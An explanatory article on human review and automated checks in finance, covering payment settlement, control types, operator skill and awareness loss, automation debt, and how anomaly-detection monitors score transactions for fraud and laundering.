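# Human review and built-in checks in automated finance

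## Automated financial processes and the checks placed on them

An automated financial process is a chain of steps that moves money, places trades, records accounting entries or decides claims without a person approving each item. Banks, trading firms, accounts departments and public agencies run them, largely because they handle so many items. CHAPS, the British system for high-value payments, settled about 208,000 payments worth £344 billion on an average working day in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *A brief introduction to the Real-Time Gross Settlement system and CHAPS*. CHAPS carries only about 0.5% of the country's payments by number.

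The operator of an automated financial process is the person or team who runs it and can change or stop it. Most items go through without anyone on the operator's side looking at them, so errors have to be caught by checks, which may be software or people.

### Four processes

To make a payment, a bank takes an instruction from a customer or its own staff, screens it (against sanctions lists, for instance) and sends the money through a payment system, the set of arrangements that carries money between banks. The familiar problems are a wrong amount, a wrong payee and an instruction given by a fraudster.

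A trader may enter one large order, such as a basket of several hundred shares, into an order management system. The system sends the order to a trading algorithm, a program that splits it into smaller orders and sends them to exchanges. Some programs also choose what to buy and sell. Either way, a typing mistake in the original entry can lead to thousands of trades before anyone rechecks it.

Invoice coding means assigning each incoming bill to a supplier, a property and a ledger account, and software increasingly proposes these assignments. *Learning from Accountants* (2026), a post by a Northeastern University academic who works with the software vendor PredictAP, describes a product that predicts each field with a confidence level and sends the invoices with the lowest confidence to a clerk. Errors are easier to correct here than in the other three processes because an accountant can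 usually re-post a wrong entry later.

An agency deciding benefit claims checks what a claimant has declared against other records, applies the eligibility rules, and pays or refuses the claim. It may also search paid claims for overpayments to recover. Here the person harmed by a mistake is outside the agency, and is sometimes the only one who knows about it.

### The path of one payment

FedNow, the instant-payment service that the US central bank runs day and night, has public rules, so it is possible to follow a payment through it closely. Suppose a customer tells her bank to send $4,000 to a builder who banks elsewhere. The Federal Reserve's *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) and an earlier product sheet, the Federal Reserve's *FedNow Service*, give the sequence:

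1. The customer enters the payment in her bank's app. Her bank screens it by its own rules, and can first request data on the receiving account from FedNow. Until the bank submits the payment, it can hold it and have someone look.
2. The bank submits a payment message. FedNow checks the signature, the format, the standing of both banks and the size of the payment. If the banks have set them up, it also applies a negative list (accounts that a bank refuses to deal with) and activity thresholds, which cap the number or total value of payments from one account over a chosen period. A payment that fails any of these goes no further.
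3. FedNow forwards the message to the builder's bank, which can accept, reject, or "accept without posting". If no answer arrives before a timeout clock runs out, FedNow rejects the payment.
4. FedNow settles the payment: it debits the account that the customer's bank uses at the central bank and credits the one that the builder's bank uses. This is final.
5. The builder's bank makes the money available to him, within a few seconds.
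6. Both banks reconcile the day's payments against FedNow's reports. If the customer's bank now discovers a mistake, it can request the money back, normally within 60 days, and the builder's bank decides whether to return it.

Steps 2 to 5 take very little time. According to the Federal Reserve's *Asked and answered* (2021), published before the service opened, a payment would time out 20 seconds after the sending bank's time stamp, and most payments were expected to settle in just a few seconds. That is too short for a person to investigate a suspicious payee, so any check between submission and settlement has to be done by software. A person can step in only before submission or after settlement.

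Other payment systems settle differently but don't give people much more opportunity to intervene. Most British electronic payments, by number, settle in batches. At the end of each cycle, the system's operator calculates the net amount each bank owes. But the Bank of England explains that banks have normally credited their customers by then.

Auditors classify checks by where they fall on a path like this one. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) writes for federal agencies, distinguishes two kinds. A preventive control is meant to avoid an unwanted event, and a detective control is meant to discover one afterwards and correct it promptly. The screening of the payment by the customer's bank and FedNow's size limit are preventive, while end-of-day reconciliation is detective. A benefits agency also uses both kinds when it checks identity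 and eligibility before paying and reviews paid claims afterwards.

GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first, since they are generally the most cost-effective, and to strengthen and speed up detective controls where prevention is impracticable. Final settlement is a good reason for that order, because a bank can stop a bad payment before step 4 by declining to send it, but afterwards can only ask for the money back.

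Some checks take place while a process is under way. A trading algorithm may take minutes or hours to work through a large order, and someone who spots an error halfway can cancel the rest of the order but not the trades already made. "Accept without posting" allows a similar check on payments. If screening software at the builder's bank finds a sign that he may not be entitled to the money, the bank can let the payment settle but keep the funds out of his account while it investigates, generally until midnight Eastern Time on the next business day. This gives a person time to make a decision that would otherwise have to be made in seconds, though the money has already left the sending bank.

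The FedNow rules also cover late checks. If the builder's bank does not respond, the payment fails, which engineers call a fail-closed design. If the negative-list or threshold check exceeds its time limit, FedNow skips that check, logs a warning code, and lets the payment continue, which they call fail-open. When processing is slow, a bank that relies on its negative list as a preventive control may learn only afterwards, from a line in a report, that the control was skipped.

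### Where people come in

Operators mostly use three arrangements. With a human in the loop, an action waits for a person's decision. With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person watches and can intervene. Under full automation, the machine acts and nobody watches individual cases, although someone may look at totals later.

The labels "in the loop", "on the loop" and "full automation" fit individual steps better than whole processes. A customer's payment might wait for a fraud analyst at her bank (in the loop) and then settle at the central bank with no one involved (full automation). If a trading desk sends orders to exchanges without waiting for approval while a team monitors the alerts, the team is on the loop.

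People also use "human in the loop" more loosely than the definition suggests. *Learning from Accountants* applies the term to systems that handle routine cases alone and hold a case for a person when it crosses a risk or uncertainty threshold, or when policy requires it. The term fits the held cases, but the rest are fully automated. According to the post, the share of cases needing serious human work should shrink over time as the software learns from the clerks' corrections. The same label could therefore cover a process in which clerks study 90% of invoices and another in which they study 1%.

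An alert is a message from monitoring software that something may be wrong, while an escalation gives a person the case and the power to decide it. The difference mattered in May 2022, when a trader at Citigroup's London trading arm entered an order thousands of times too large. According to the *Final Notice* (2024), a penalty decision by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large British banks and investment firms, hundreds of alerts about oversized orders went to a team that did not react to them, and the trader eventually found the mistake. Another British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), criticised the firm for being too slow to escalate its internal alerts.

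The same notice gives working definitions of two kinds of limit. A hard block stops a trade once it hits a set threshold, and the individual trader cannot override it. A soft block also appears at a threshold, but the trader may override it, so its usefulness depends on how much attention the trader gives it. A hard block does not depend on anyone's attention, but it also stops unusual orders that are correct, and someone must then have the authority to let them through.

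### The second person

Long before financial software, offices had a rule that one person enters a transaction and another approves it. Bankers sometimes call this the four-eyes principle. It is a form of what auditors call segregation of duties, which GAO describes as separating the authority to approve a transaction, the custody of the assets, and the accounting for them. The main purpose is to prevent fraud, waste and abuse, since a clerk who wants to steal needs an accomplice. GAO acknowledges that two people can still defeat it by colluding.

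Honest error is a different problem, because two careful people can miss the same thing. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025) describes a case from April 2024, drawing on an internal account and people familiar with the incident. In mid-March, a sanctions check had blocked four transactions, totaling $280, on their way to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank quickly cleared them, but they stayed stuck in the system. The technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field was prefilled with 15 zeros that the user had to delete, but the employee did not do so. A second official assigned to check the entry approved it for processing the next morning, and the bank credited the account with $81 trillion.

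Ninety minutes after the entry posted, a third employee noticed that the bank's balances looked wrong, and the bank reversed the entry several hours later. No money left Citigroup. The bank told Estrada (2025, *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*) that its "detective controls" had found the error and that its "preventative controls" would have stopped any funds from leaving. It also said that a payment of that size could not have gone out.

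A limit that would probably stop an $81 trillion error may still let through a smaller one. In 2020 Citigroup mistakenly sent $900 million to creditors of the cosmetics group Revlon. Gandel and Franklin saw an internal report listing 10 near misses of $1 billion or more at the bank in 2024, down from 13 the year before. In a near miss, the bank processes a wrong amount but can recover it. Banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, so there is no full public count to show how unusual Citigroup's record is. Several former regulators and bank risk managers thought that errors of this size were rare at other banks.

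Citigroup concluded that it should eliminate manual processes and automate more of its controls. GAO also generally favors automated controls because it considers them less prone to human error. The episode partly supports that view, since both people assigned to the entry missed an absurd figure. But a person also caught the error, and the episode began when software stopped a payment that staff then found acceptable.

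### Four working parts and four outcomes

A modern check on an automated process has up to four parts. The monitor is software that tracks the process and scores how likely each item, or the state of the whole system, is to be wrong. Its designers may write its rules by hand or train it on past data; a monitor trained this way is called a learned monitor. The escalation rule determines which of the monitor's findings go to a person, and to whom. The reviewer is the person who receives an escalated case and decides it. The automatic limit is a control that acts without human involvement, such as a hard block on a single payment or order, or a halt to an entire trading system.

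The first three parts depend on one another, and all must work before the payment settles. Even if a monitor scores a fraudulent payment correctly, this achieves little if the escalation rule filters the case out or the case lands in the queue of someone on leave. A reviewer who reaches the right decision an hour after final settlement is too late to prevent the loss. GAO likewise says that the effectiveness of detective controls depends on how promptly someone corrects what they find. Citigroup's 90 minutes were soon enough for an entry between two of its own ledgers, but would have been far too late on an instant-payment network, where protection would have rested on the automatic limit. For a single FedNow payment, that limit was to be $500,000 in the plans before launch. The Federal Reserve's *FedNow Service will raise transaction limit to $10 million* announced the present limit, and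 individual banks may set theirs lower.

Whatever the monitor does with an item, the result is one of four:

| | The item is bad | The item is good |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags it | Right alert | False alarm |
| The monitor does not flag it | Miss | Correct pass |

A "bad" item here is one that is actually wrong or harmful, not just unusual. If a customer who has never sent more than $500 pays the deposit on a house, the payment is an anomaly because it departs from the pattern the monitor has learned. A flag on that payment is still a false alarm if she meant to make it. The share of flags that are false alarms depends heavily on how rare bad items are.

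The same grid applies to human checkers. The second official's approval of $81 trillion was a miss. The sanctions screen that stopped the original $280 payment raised a false alarm, as far as anyone has reported. The payment stayed stuck after the alarm was cleared, and the workaround produced the far larger error, which shows that the harm from a false alarm can go beyond the reviewer's lost time.

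Operators are more likely to learn about a mistaken flag than about a problem the checks missed. A reviewer who opens a flagged case will often find out whether the flag was right. No one routinely opens the cases that passed, so operators discover a miss only when a customer complains, a balance fails to reconcile or an auditor happens to draw that file, and they never discover some misses.

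## How operators lose control as automation grows

Being responsible for an automated process does not guarantee the ability to change or stop it. Someone may have access to the off switch of a payment system and still be too late, too out of practice or too poorly informed to use it well. The argument that automation makes this more likely draws on factory psychology, aviation, medicine and finance. Put together, it runs:

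1. People who no longer do a task lose the skill to do it.
2. People who only watch a system lose track of what state it is in.
3. The machine acts faster than people can respond.
4. An organisation that automates steps one at a time can end up with no point at which a person could take over.
5. So operators' control shrinks as automation grows, unless someone designs limits and points of intervention into the process.

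Any one of the problems described in the first four claims may be enough to make an operator lose control of a particular process. Even a skilled operator can do little with only 20 seconds to act, and having an hour helps little if the operator cannot tell what the system is doing. The argument can therefore hold even if some of these claims are wrong.

### Losing the skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a classic paper about process plants and flight decks, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over is a skill that needs practice. Experienced plant operators can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the output settles smoothly, while inexperienced operators overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target.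 Because this skill fades without use, a veteran who has spent years watching may perform like a novice. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

Bainbridge argued that knowledge also depends on practice. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

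Her point about knowledge applies to finance better than her point about manual dexterity, which matters little in processing payments. Lack of practice may have contributed to Citigroup's $81 trillion error, which an employee made on a rarely used screen, although the screen's prefilled zeros could also have misled someone who used it often.

In medicine, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen during bowel examinations. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction,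 to give doctors time to get used to the tool.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop of six percentage points ran from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

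However, the study did not randomly assign exposure to AI, and the centres' workload also changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first, and busier doctors may miss more. The drop was also largest at the two centres with the highest starting rates, where some decline toward the average would be unsurprising. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

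It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill. The researchers suspect that relying on the software made the doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off. They also argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months for unrelated reasons. By the same reasoning, it seems unlikely that three months of part-time AI use wore away decades of training. A change in attention habits seems more plausible, and it might reverse quickly, but nobody followed the doctors to find out.

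The closest parallel in finance is an analyst who reviews transactions after software has highlighted the suspicious ones. Both the analyst and the doctors search for rare targets while a machine points out candidates. The parallel is weaker for a payments team that must restart a failed system, because that task is diagnosis. The effect could also be larger under full automation, which leaves people with no practice, whereas the doctors still performed every examination themselves. A bank could measure its own analysts in much the same way, by turning off the highlighting for a random share of cases and counting what they find.

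### Losing track

Even a skilled person taking over a system needs to know what it is doing at that moment. Psychologists call this knowledge situation awareness. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In that time they formed predictions and partial decisions that they could not get from a list of current readings. When an alarm calls an operator to an automated plant, the operator has none of these and must either act on very little information or spend time catching up.

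Continuous watching does not solve the problem. Bainbridge, drawing on vigilance experiments from around 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore use automatic alarms, but someone must then notice if an alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write numbers down without taking them in. A good automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Software that automatically resends failed payment messages could similarly hide a deteriorating connection.

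Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested the loss of awareness by having participants do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions from stored rules, which then failed. Lower awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working through a problem to passively receiving an answer. If they are right, a bank can reduce the problem without returning to manual work, for instance by having staff form their own view of a case before they see the machine's.

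Drivers show a related weakness. In two simulator experiments, with 24 and 27 participants, Stanton and colleagues compared four levels of automation, from manual driving to highly automated driving. Participants also had a second task, and about every three minutes an event required them to intervene. They responded quickly to obvious events but often missed a failure of the automation itself when the car was moving slowly. A payments supervisor may go weeks without a real failure, so the drivers' conditions were, if anything, easier.

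*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes earlier research on how the degree of automation affects awareness and manual skill as somewhat mixed. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled the 18 experiments on the question that met its criteria. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study complex workplaces, doubt that data of this kind can predict how people will perform in a reasonably complex system.

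That doubt is fairly strong for finance, because a trading floor has several people watching, many screens, and colleagues who can phone an exchange. These may help people stay aware of what the automation is doing, or they may let each person assume that someone else is watching. The delay does seem likely to carry over, since someone who has not been following a process will need time to work out what it is doing. How much harm the delay does depends on the process.

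### Losing the race

In trading, people can have less than a second to intervene. *Moore's Law versus Murphy's Law* (Kirilenko and Lo, 2013) reviews five incidents in automated markets. One is a manipulation that the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalised in 2012. A trader offered 1,000 shares for sale at $101.34, then placed eleven buy orders at rising prices, which made demand look stronger than it was. She sold all 1,000 shares and cancelled the buy orders. The whole sequence took 839 milliseconds. In another case, the stock exchange BATS listed its own shares at $15.25 in March 2012, and a software bug sent the price below a tenth of a cent in a second and a half.

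Both events were over before a supervisor watching live could have noticed them. Kirilenko and Lo concluded that the success of algorithmic trading had left people with a marginal role in a faster and more complex market. Controls that depend on experienced judgment work at human speed, so losses can mount before anyone notices them. Competition may make this worse, because if a safety check slows down orders, a firm that drops it gains an advantage over firms that keep it. Kirilenko and Lo described this "race to the bottom" as a possibility and did not measure how many firms had dropped such checks.

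When Facebook went public in May 2012, heavy demand slowed the Nasdaq software that calculated the opening price. It could normally do this in under 40 microseconds, but that day it took up to five milliseconds. Investors could still change their orders during the calculation. Each change forced a new calculation, during which more changes arrived, and this loop continued until people intervened. The shares opened half an hour late, and some estimates put the cost to traders at $100 million. Nobody could have followed the individual calculations, but people were still needed to break the loop and had time to do it.

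In August 2007, some of the most successful computer-driven hedge funds suffered record losses over four days. Lo and a co-author later proposed that one or more large funds had sold quickly, perhaps to raise cash, which moved prices against funds with similar holdings and led them to sell too. The managers had days to respond, but their losses came from other funds' trades, so if each manager had reacted faster, the losses might well have grown.

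Some automated financial processes move too fast for a person to intervene. These include high-speed trading and instant payments, which settle almost as soon as they are submitted. Invoice coding leaves more time, since an accountant can usually correct an entry weeks later. Benefit decisions fall in between. An official has time to examine any single claim, but software can issue many wrong decisions before anyone receives the first complaint.

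### Losing the place to step in

Operators seldom automate a whole process in one decision. They automate a step, find that it works, and move on to the next. In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), of the Spanish bank Santander's AI research lab, call the accumulated risk automation debt, after the technical debt that programmers build up by taking shortcuts. Their protocol scores a role on four risks before a firm automates it: loss of unwritten know-how, loss of resilience, exposure to regulation, and loss of trust. Automation debt is a separate measure for a process with several steps.

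Their example is a loan application with five steps:

1. digitising the applicant's documents
2. verifying the applicant's identity
3. fetching a credit report
4. scoring the application with an underwriting model
5. generating the offer

If each of the five steps passes the protocol's tests for safe automation and the lender automates them all, an application goes from paper to offer with no person involved.

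Suppose the digitising step misreads a monthly income of $3,800 as $38,000. The other four steps then work as intended. The identity check passes because the name and address are correct, the credit report is accurate, the underwriting model correctly scores the figures it receives, and the last step writes an offer that matches the score. An underwriter with the payslip might have noticed the extra zero, and that underwriter was still there to catch mistakes when the lender assessed the digitising step on its own.

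Rodríguez Arias and colleagues measure the automated share of a process by the time its steps take:

automated share = handling time of the automated steps ÷ handling time of all steps

The measure triggers a warning when the share is 0.80 or more, unless a regulation requires human involvement in at least one step. In the loan example, all five steps take about the same time. If all five are automated, the share is 5/5, or 1.00, and the warning appears. If consumer-credit rules require a person to oversee the underwriting, the share falls to 4/5, or 0.80, which is still high enough for a warning, but the legal requirement cancels it.

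Without the legal exception, the share would again be 0.80 and the warning would stay, even if the lender chose to keep the same person at the same step. The distinction makes sense because a firm can cut a voluntary reviewer in the next budget round more easily than a compulsory one. But a legal requirement does not make the reviewer alert, skilled or quick. In the protocol's terms, the underwriting step becomes "hybrid", meaning the AI executes and a human supervises. The recovery point is therefore a person who watches, a role that Bainbridge thought was very hard to fill.

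Weighting by time also doesn't measure whether a person can catch errors. If underwriting took as long as the other four steps together and a person still did it, the automated share would be only 0.50. The share would be the same whether the underwriter could see the original documents or only the model's inputs, even though the underwriter could catch the misread income only by seeing the documents.

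Rodríguez Arias and colleagues propose the 0.80 threshold but give no data showing that processes above it fail more often or recover more slowly than those below it. The lab set the protocol's weights and gate thresholds by consensus, and a study comparing the protocol's verdicts with the outcomes of past automation decisions had no results when they published. The example shows that five acceptable decisions can, in principle, add up to a process nobody would have approved as a whole, but how often this happens in real lending is unknown. A lender can also avoid it without returning to underwriter review of every application, for instance by holding the money for a large loan until someone has checked the loan against the original documents.

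### The case against worrying

People were often bad at exercising the control they lose to automation. Firms automate partly because people mistype, skip checks and get tired. Kirilenko and Lo, who also warn of automation's risks, list lower costs and less human error among its benefits. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues find invoice entry safe to automate from end to end, scoring it zero for loss of know-how and 0.10 overall, against a cut-off of 0.60. Clerks' loss of skill at this kind of work is therefore a minor concern.

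Manual fallback can also be more dangerous than the machine, as Citigroup's workaround showed. People are likely to be worse at a fallback the less often they use it, so a machine that rarely fails also makes its fallback less safe. Keeping people involved can hurt performance too. Bainbridge cites a 1980 experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

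The endoscopy figures can also support this side. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If AI raised the Polish starting rate of 28.4% by that much, to 36.5%, and doctors dropped to 22.4% whenever it was off, patients as a group would still be better off as long as the AI ran in more than about 43% of examinations. The Polish data are less encouraging, since doctors there found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with the AI on, which is not clearly different from the rate before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that part of the gain in earlier trials came from doctors in the comparison group doing worse than usual without AI. Still, the harm from losing unaided skill grows with how often people have to work unaided and how much is at stake when they do.

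Operators can preserve their skills through practice. Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or training them on simulators. She thought a crude simulator was enough to teach basic behaviour, but fast reactions needed a realistic one. Similarly, a bank could have staff process a sample of payments manually each week and rehearse an outage twice a year. Drills can't simulate faults that nobody has imagined, so for those she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. A training budget is hard to defend when nothing has gone wrong for years, but she also saw that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training.

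*The ironies of human factors (2025)* argues that engineers tend to treat the variability of human performance as a liability, even though procedures and automation would seldom work without people's ability to adapt. For example, a person caught Citigroup's error.

These objections seriously weaken one conclusion that people draw from the argument, that firms should keep humans doing the work or at least watching it being done. They weaken the call for designed limits much less, because if people are error-prone, slow and out of practice, firms have a reason to want some protection that does not depend on them.

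### What "unbounded" has to mean

If "unbounded" automation simply meant a lot of automation, the argument would fail, because invoice coding can be almost entirely automatic and leave the accountant in control. The quantity that matters is the harm a process can do before someone able to stop it does so. A rough formula is

possible harm = harm per minute × minutes until a capable person stops it

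where the minutes include noticing the problem, understanding it and acting. Suppose a faulty process pays out $1 million a minute. If the operator notices after 10 minutes, takes 20 to work out what is happening and needs 5 to shut it down, the loss is $35 million. Lost skill and lost awareness add minutes, and speed raises the harm per minute. When a chain of automated steps has no place to step in, the clock may run until a customer complains.

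A process is unbounded here when nothing caps this product at a level the operator has decided it can bear. A limit of $5 million an hour on total payouts would reduce the $35 million loss to $5 million at most, whether or not the operator was awake. With this definition, the conclusion follows from the parts of the premises that the evidence supports. In trading and instant payments, speed alone is enough to support it. For slower processes the evidence is weaker: laboratory findings about delayed responses, one observational study of unaided performance, and a worked example about loans. This evidence supports only the conclusion that operators of slower processes can lose control and should check whether they have.

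Bainbridge proposed much the same remedy as Kirilenko and Lo did thirty years later. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. Kirilenko and Lo called for "safeguards-heavy" regulation, with protections at several levels of the system. These protections would work at machine speed, alongside human oversight.

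But a cap has to hold when conditions are bad. FedNow's activity thresholds fail open when processing is slow, so they are not a firm bound. A cap on money also doesn't help someone whose benefit claim a machine has wrongly refused. That person needs an official with the time and authority to reopen the case. Bainbridge's question about alarms applies to limits as well. Someone who still understands the process has to notice when a limit has stopped working or no longer fits the business.

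## How a learned monitor detects an anomaly

When a process handles a million items a day, there are too many for people to check individually, so a learned monitor screens them for faults. It converts each record into numbers, called features, and combines them into a single score. The operator sets a threshold, and any item that scores above it triggers an alert.

### What the monitor watches

A payments monitor can score single transactions or the recent behaviour of a whole account. Auditors score journal entries, the individual postings in a company's ledger. Investment banks check the output of their daily risk calculations, which estimate what each trade is worth and how much it would gain or lose if markets moved. An operator can also monitor the process itself by counting payments per minute, rejected messages or items waiting in a queue. These counts can reveal a broken system even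 when each payment looks normal.

A single reading needs only simple statistics. Peysakhovich and Sieradzki (2026), in *How to spot outliers*, a study of risk calculations at the Swiss bank UBS, use several measures, including the robust z-score:

score = (new value − median of past values) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between a past value and the median. The constant makes the score comparable to a count of standard deviations when the values follow a bell curve. Suppose a payment system usually rejects 40 messages a minute, with a MAD of 5. A minute with 90 rejections scores 50 ÷ 7.4, or about 6.7, which is far outside the normal range.

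### From records to features

Most monitors have to weigh many attributes at once, because a bad payment often looks normal on its own. Suppose a shop normally pays two or three suppliers a day, but in the past hour its account has sent $150 to each of six people it had never paid before. This pattern appears only in features that describe the account's recent history.

Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, build features of this kind for payments that people send by phone. Three of them are:

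- **Velocity**, the total amount in a time window divided by the window's length. The shop's is $900 an hour.
- **Burstiness**, (σ − μ) ÷ (σ + μ), where μ is the average gap between transactions and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. Perfectly regular payments give −1. Gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 21 hours give 0.23.
- **Counterparty concentration**, the sum of the squares of each counterparty's share. It is 1 if everything goes to one recipient and about 0.17 if it goes equally to six.

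The calculation for each payment uses only earlier events. If it also used later ones, the monitor would do well in tests because of information it could never have in live use.

Timing features help because fraud tends to come in bursts. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) uses a set of card payments in which 37.5% of frauds came within a minute of the previous one. If the 492 frauds had been spread randomly over the two days of data, the share would have been about 16%.

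The choice of features also limits what any method can detect. *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* (Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues, 2026) turns each journal entry into a row of 92 numbers. These cover the amount, the accounts, the tax rate, the employee who made the entry and the delay between the document's date and its entry. The rows leave out the free text and the time of day, so a model trained on them cannot detect that someone posted an entry at midnight.

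### Supervised classifiers

A bank that has past cases with known outcomes can train a supervised classifier on them. One of the simplest is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights until confirmed frauds tend to score high and legitimate payments low. With invented weights, z might start at −7, a 0.09% chance of fraud. The shop's high velocity adds 2.5 and its six new recipients add 2, bringing z to −2.5 and the score to 7.6%. The unusual activity in that hour has raised the estimated chance of fraud more than eightyfold, but the payment is still probably legitimate.

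Nahimana and Gaba got their best single-model results from LightGBM, a program for gradient boosting. It adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. Trees can capture combinations of signals, for instance that high velocity matters only when the recipients are new.

Fraud is rare, which makes it hard to train a classifier to detect it. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, a classifier that passes every payment is 99.9% accurate but catches no fraud. Developers therefore give each illicit payment more weight in training. When Nahimana and Gaba removed this weighting, the share of laundering that LightGBM caught at a strict threshold fell from 3.8% to 1.9%. When they instead removed the features that describe account behaviour, it fell to 2.3%.

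Classifiers are good at finding repeats of known schemes but weak at finding schemes that investigators have never confirmed, because the training data contain either no examples of them or mislabeled ones.

### Isolation forests

An isolation forest needs no confirmed cases. It relies on the idea that an unusual record is easy to separate from the rest:

1. Draw a random sample of records.
2. Pick a feature at random and a random cut-off within its range, and split the sample in two.
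3. Keep splitting each part in the same way until the records stand alone.
4. Count the splits it took to isolate each record. This count is the record's path length.
5. Repeat with many random trees and average the path lengths.

If every payment in the sample is below $2,000 except one of $90,000, a random cut on the amount will isolate that payment about 98% of the time. Isolating a $150 payment may take 20 cuts.

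The score puts the average path length on a scale from 0 to 1:

s(x, n) = 2^(−E[h(x)] ÷ c(n))

Here E[h(x)] is the average path length of record x, n is the sample size, and c(n) is the average path length expected in a random tree of that size. *Hybrid Autoencoder-Isolation Forest approach for time series anomaly detection* (2026), which applies the method to a particle accelerator, gives c(n) as 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n, where H(m) is approximately ln(m) + 0.577. *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* (2024), a survey, uses the same kind of normalisation.

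Nahimana and Gaba chose samples of 10,000 records, for which c(n) is about 17.6. A payment that takes 6 splits on average scores 0.79, while one that takes 20 scores 0.45. A path of average length always gives a score of 0.5.

Pelletier (2024) proved in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* that the method effectively finds points that lie geometrically apart from the others. It can therefore miss a criminal who sends ordinary amounts at ordinary times and flag an honest customer who pays a house deposit. With the threshold set to give about one alert per 10,000 transactions, the isolation forest raised roughly 128 alerts on the laundering data, of which one was correct.

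### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. The narrow middle of the network has room only for common patterns, so unusual records come back distorted. *Detection of Anomalies in Large Scale Accounting Data using Deep Autoencoder Networks* (2017) applied this to journal entries. The usual procedure, which *Anomaly Detection in Double-entry Bookkeeping Data by Federated Learning System* (2025) also follows, is to train the network on normal records only and then flag new records with a large reconstruction error:

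error = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the record's features and x̂₁, x̂₂ are the rebuilt values. Suppose a record has scaled features of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, and the network returns 0.4, 0.2 and 0.7. The error is 0.25 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.27. For a familiar record, each feature might be off by only 0.01, for a total error of 0.0003.

This method works well for detecting unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as a payroll clerk posting to a vehicle account. It misses bad records that resemble good ones. A bank can also remove only the fraud it knows about from its "normal" training data, so the network may learn to rebuild undetected fraud as well.

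On the laundering data, the autoencoder did better than the isolation forest at a similar alert volume. 27% of its alerts were right, although it found only 2.5% of the laundering. Gronewald and colleagues found the opposite on ledger entries, where their autoencoder caught 138 of 573 planted anomalies and their isolation forest caught 554. Part of that gap comes from the thresholds. They set the autoencoder to flag the worst 1% of entries, which was only 511, so it could not have caught all 573. The isolation forest raised 6,100 alerts, but only 9% of them were right, compared with 27% of the autoencoder's.

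### Following money between accounts

Laundering often involves a chain of transfers that look unremarkable one by one. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (Tariq and Hassani, 2026) treats accounts as points and transfers as arrows between them. Its features describe three account roles: a dispenser starts a flow of dirty money, a passthrough forwards it to hide the trail, and a sink is where it ends up.

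The program measures a flow by following an account's largest transfers for up to five steps and counting how much money could have moved on at each step. If A sends B $8,000 and B sends C $20,000, at most $8,000 counts as A's money reaching C. One version of the calculation also requires the transfers to occur in the right order.

The program also groups accounts into communities, using a weight for the link from each sender to each recipient:

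weight = amount sent ÷ sender's total outgoings + amount sent ÷ recipient's total receipts

Suppose a launderer sends $9,000 of an account's $10,000 in outgoing payments through a busy company that receives $900,000 in total. The transfer's weight is 0.9 + 0.01, which is its share of the account's outgoing payments plus its share of the company's receipts. The second share is small because the company receives so much, but the first still exposes the transfer.

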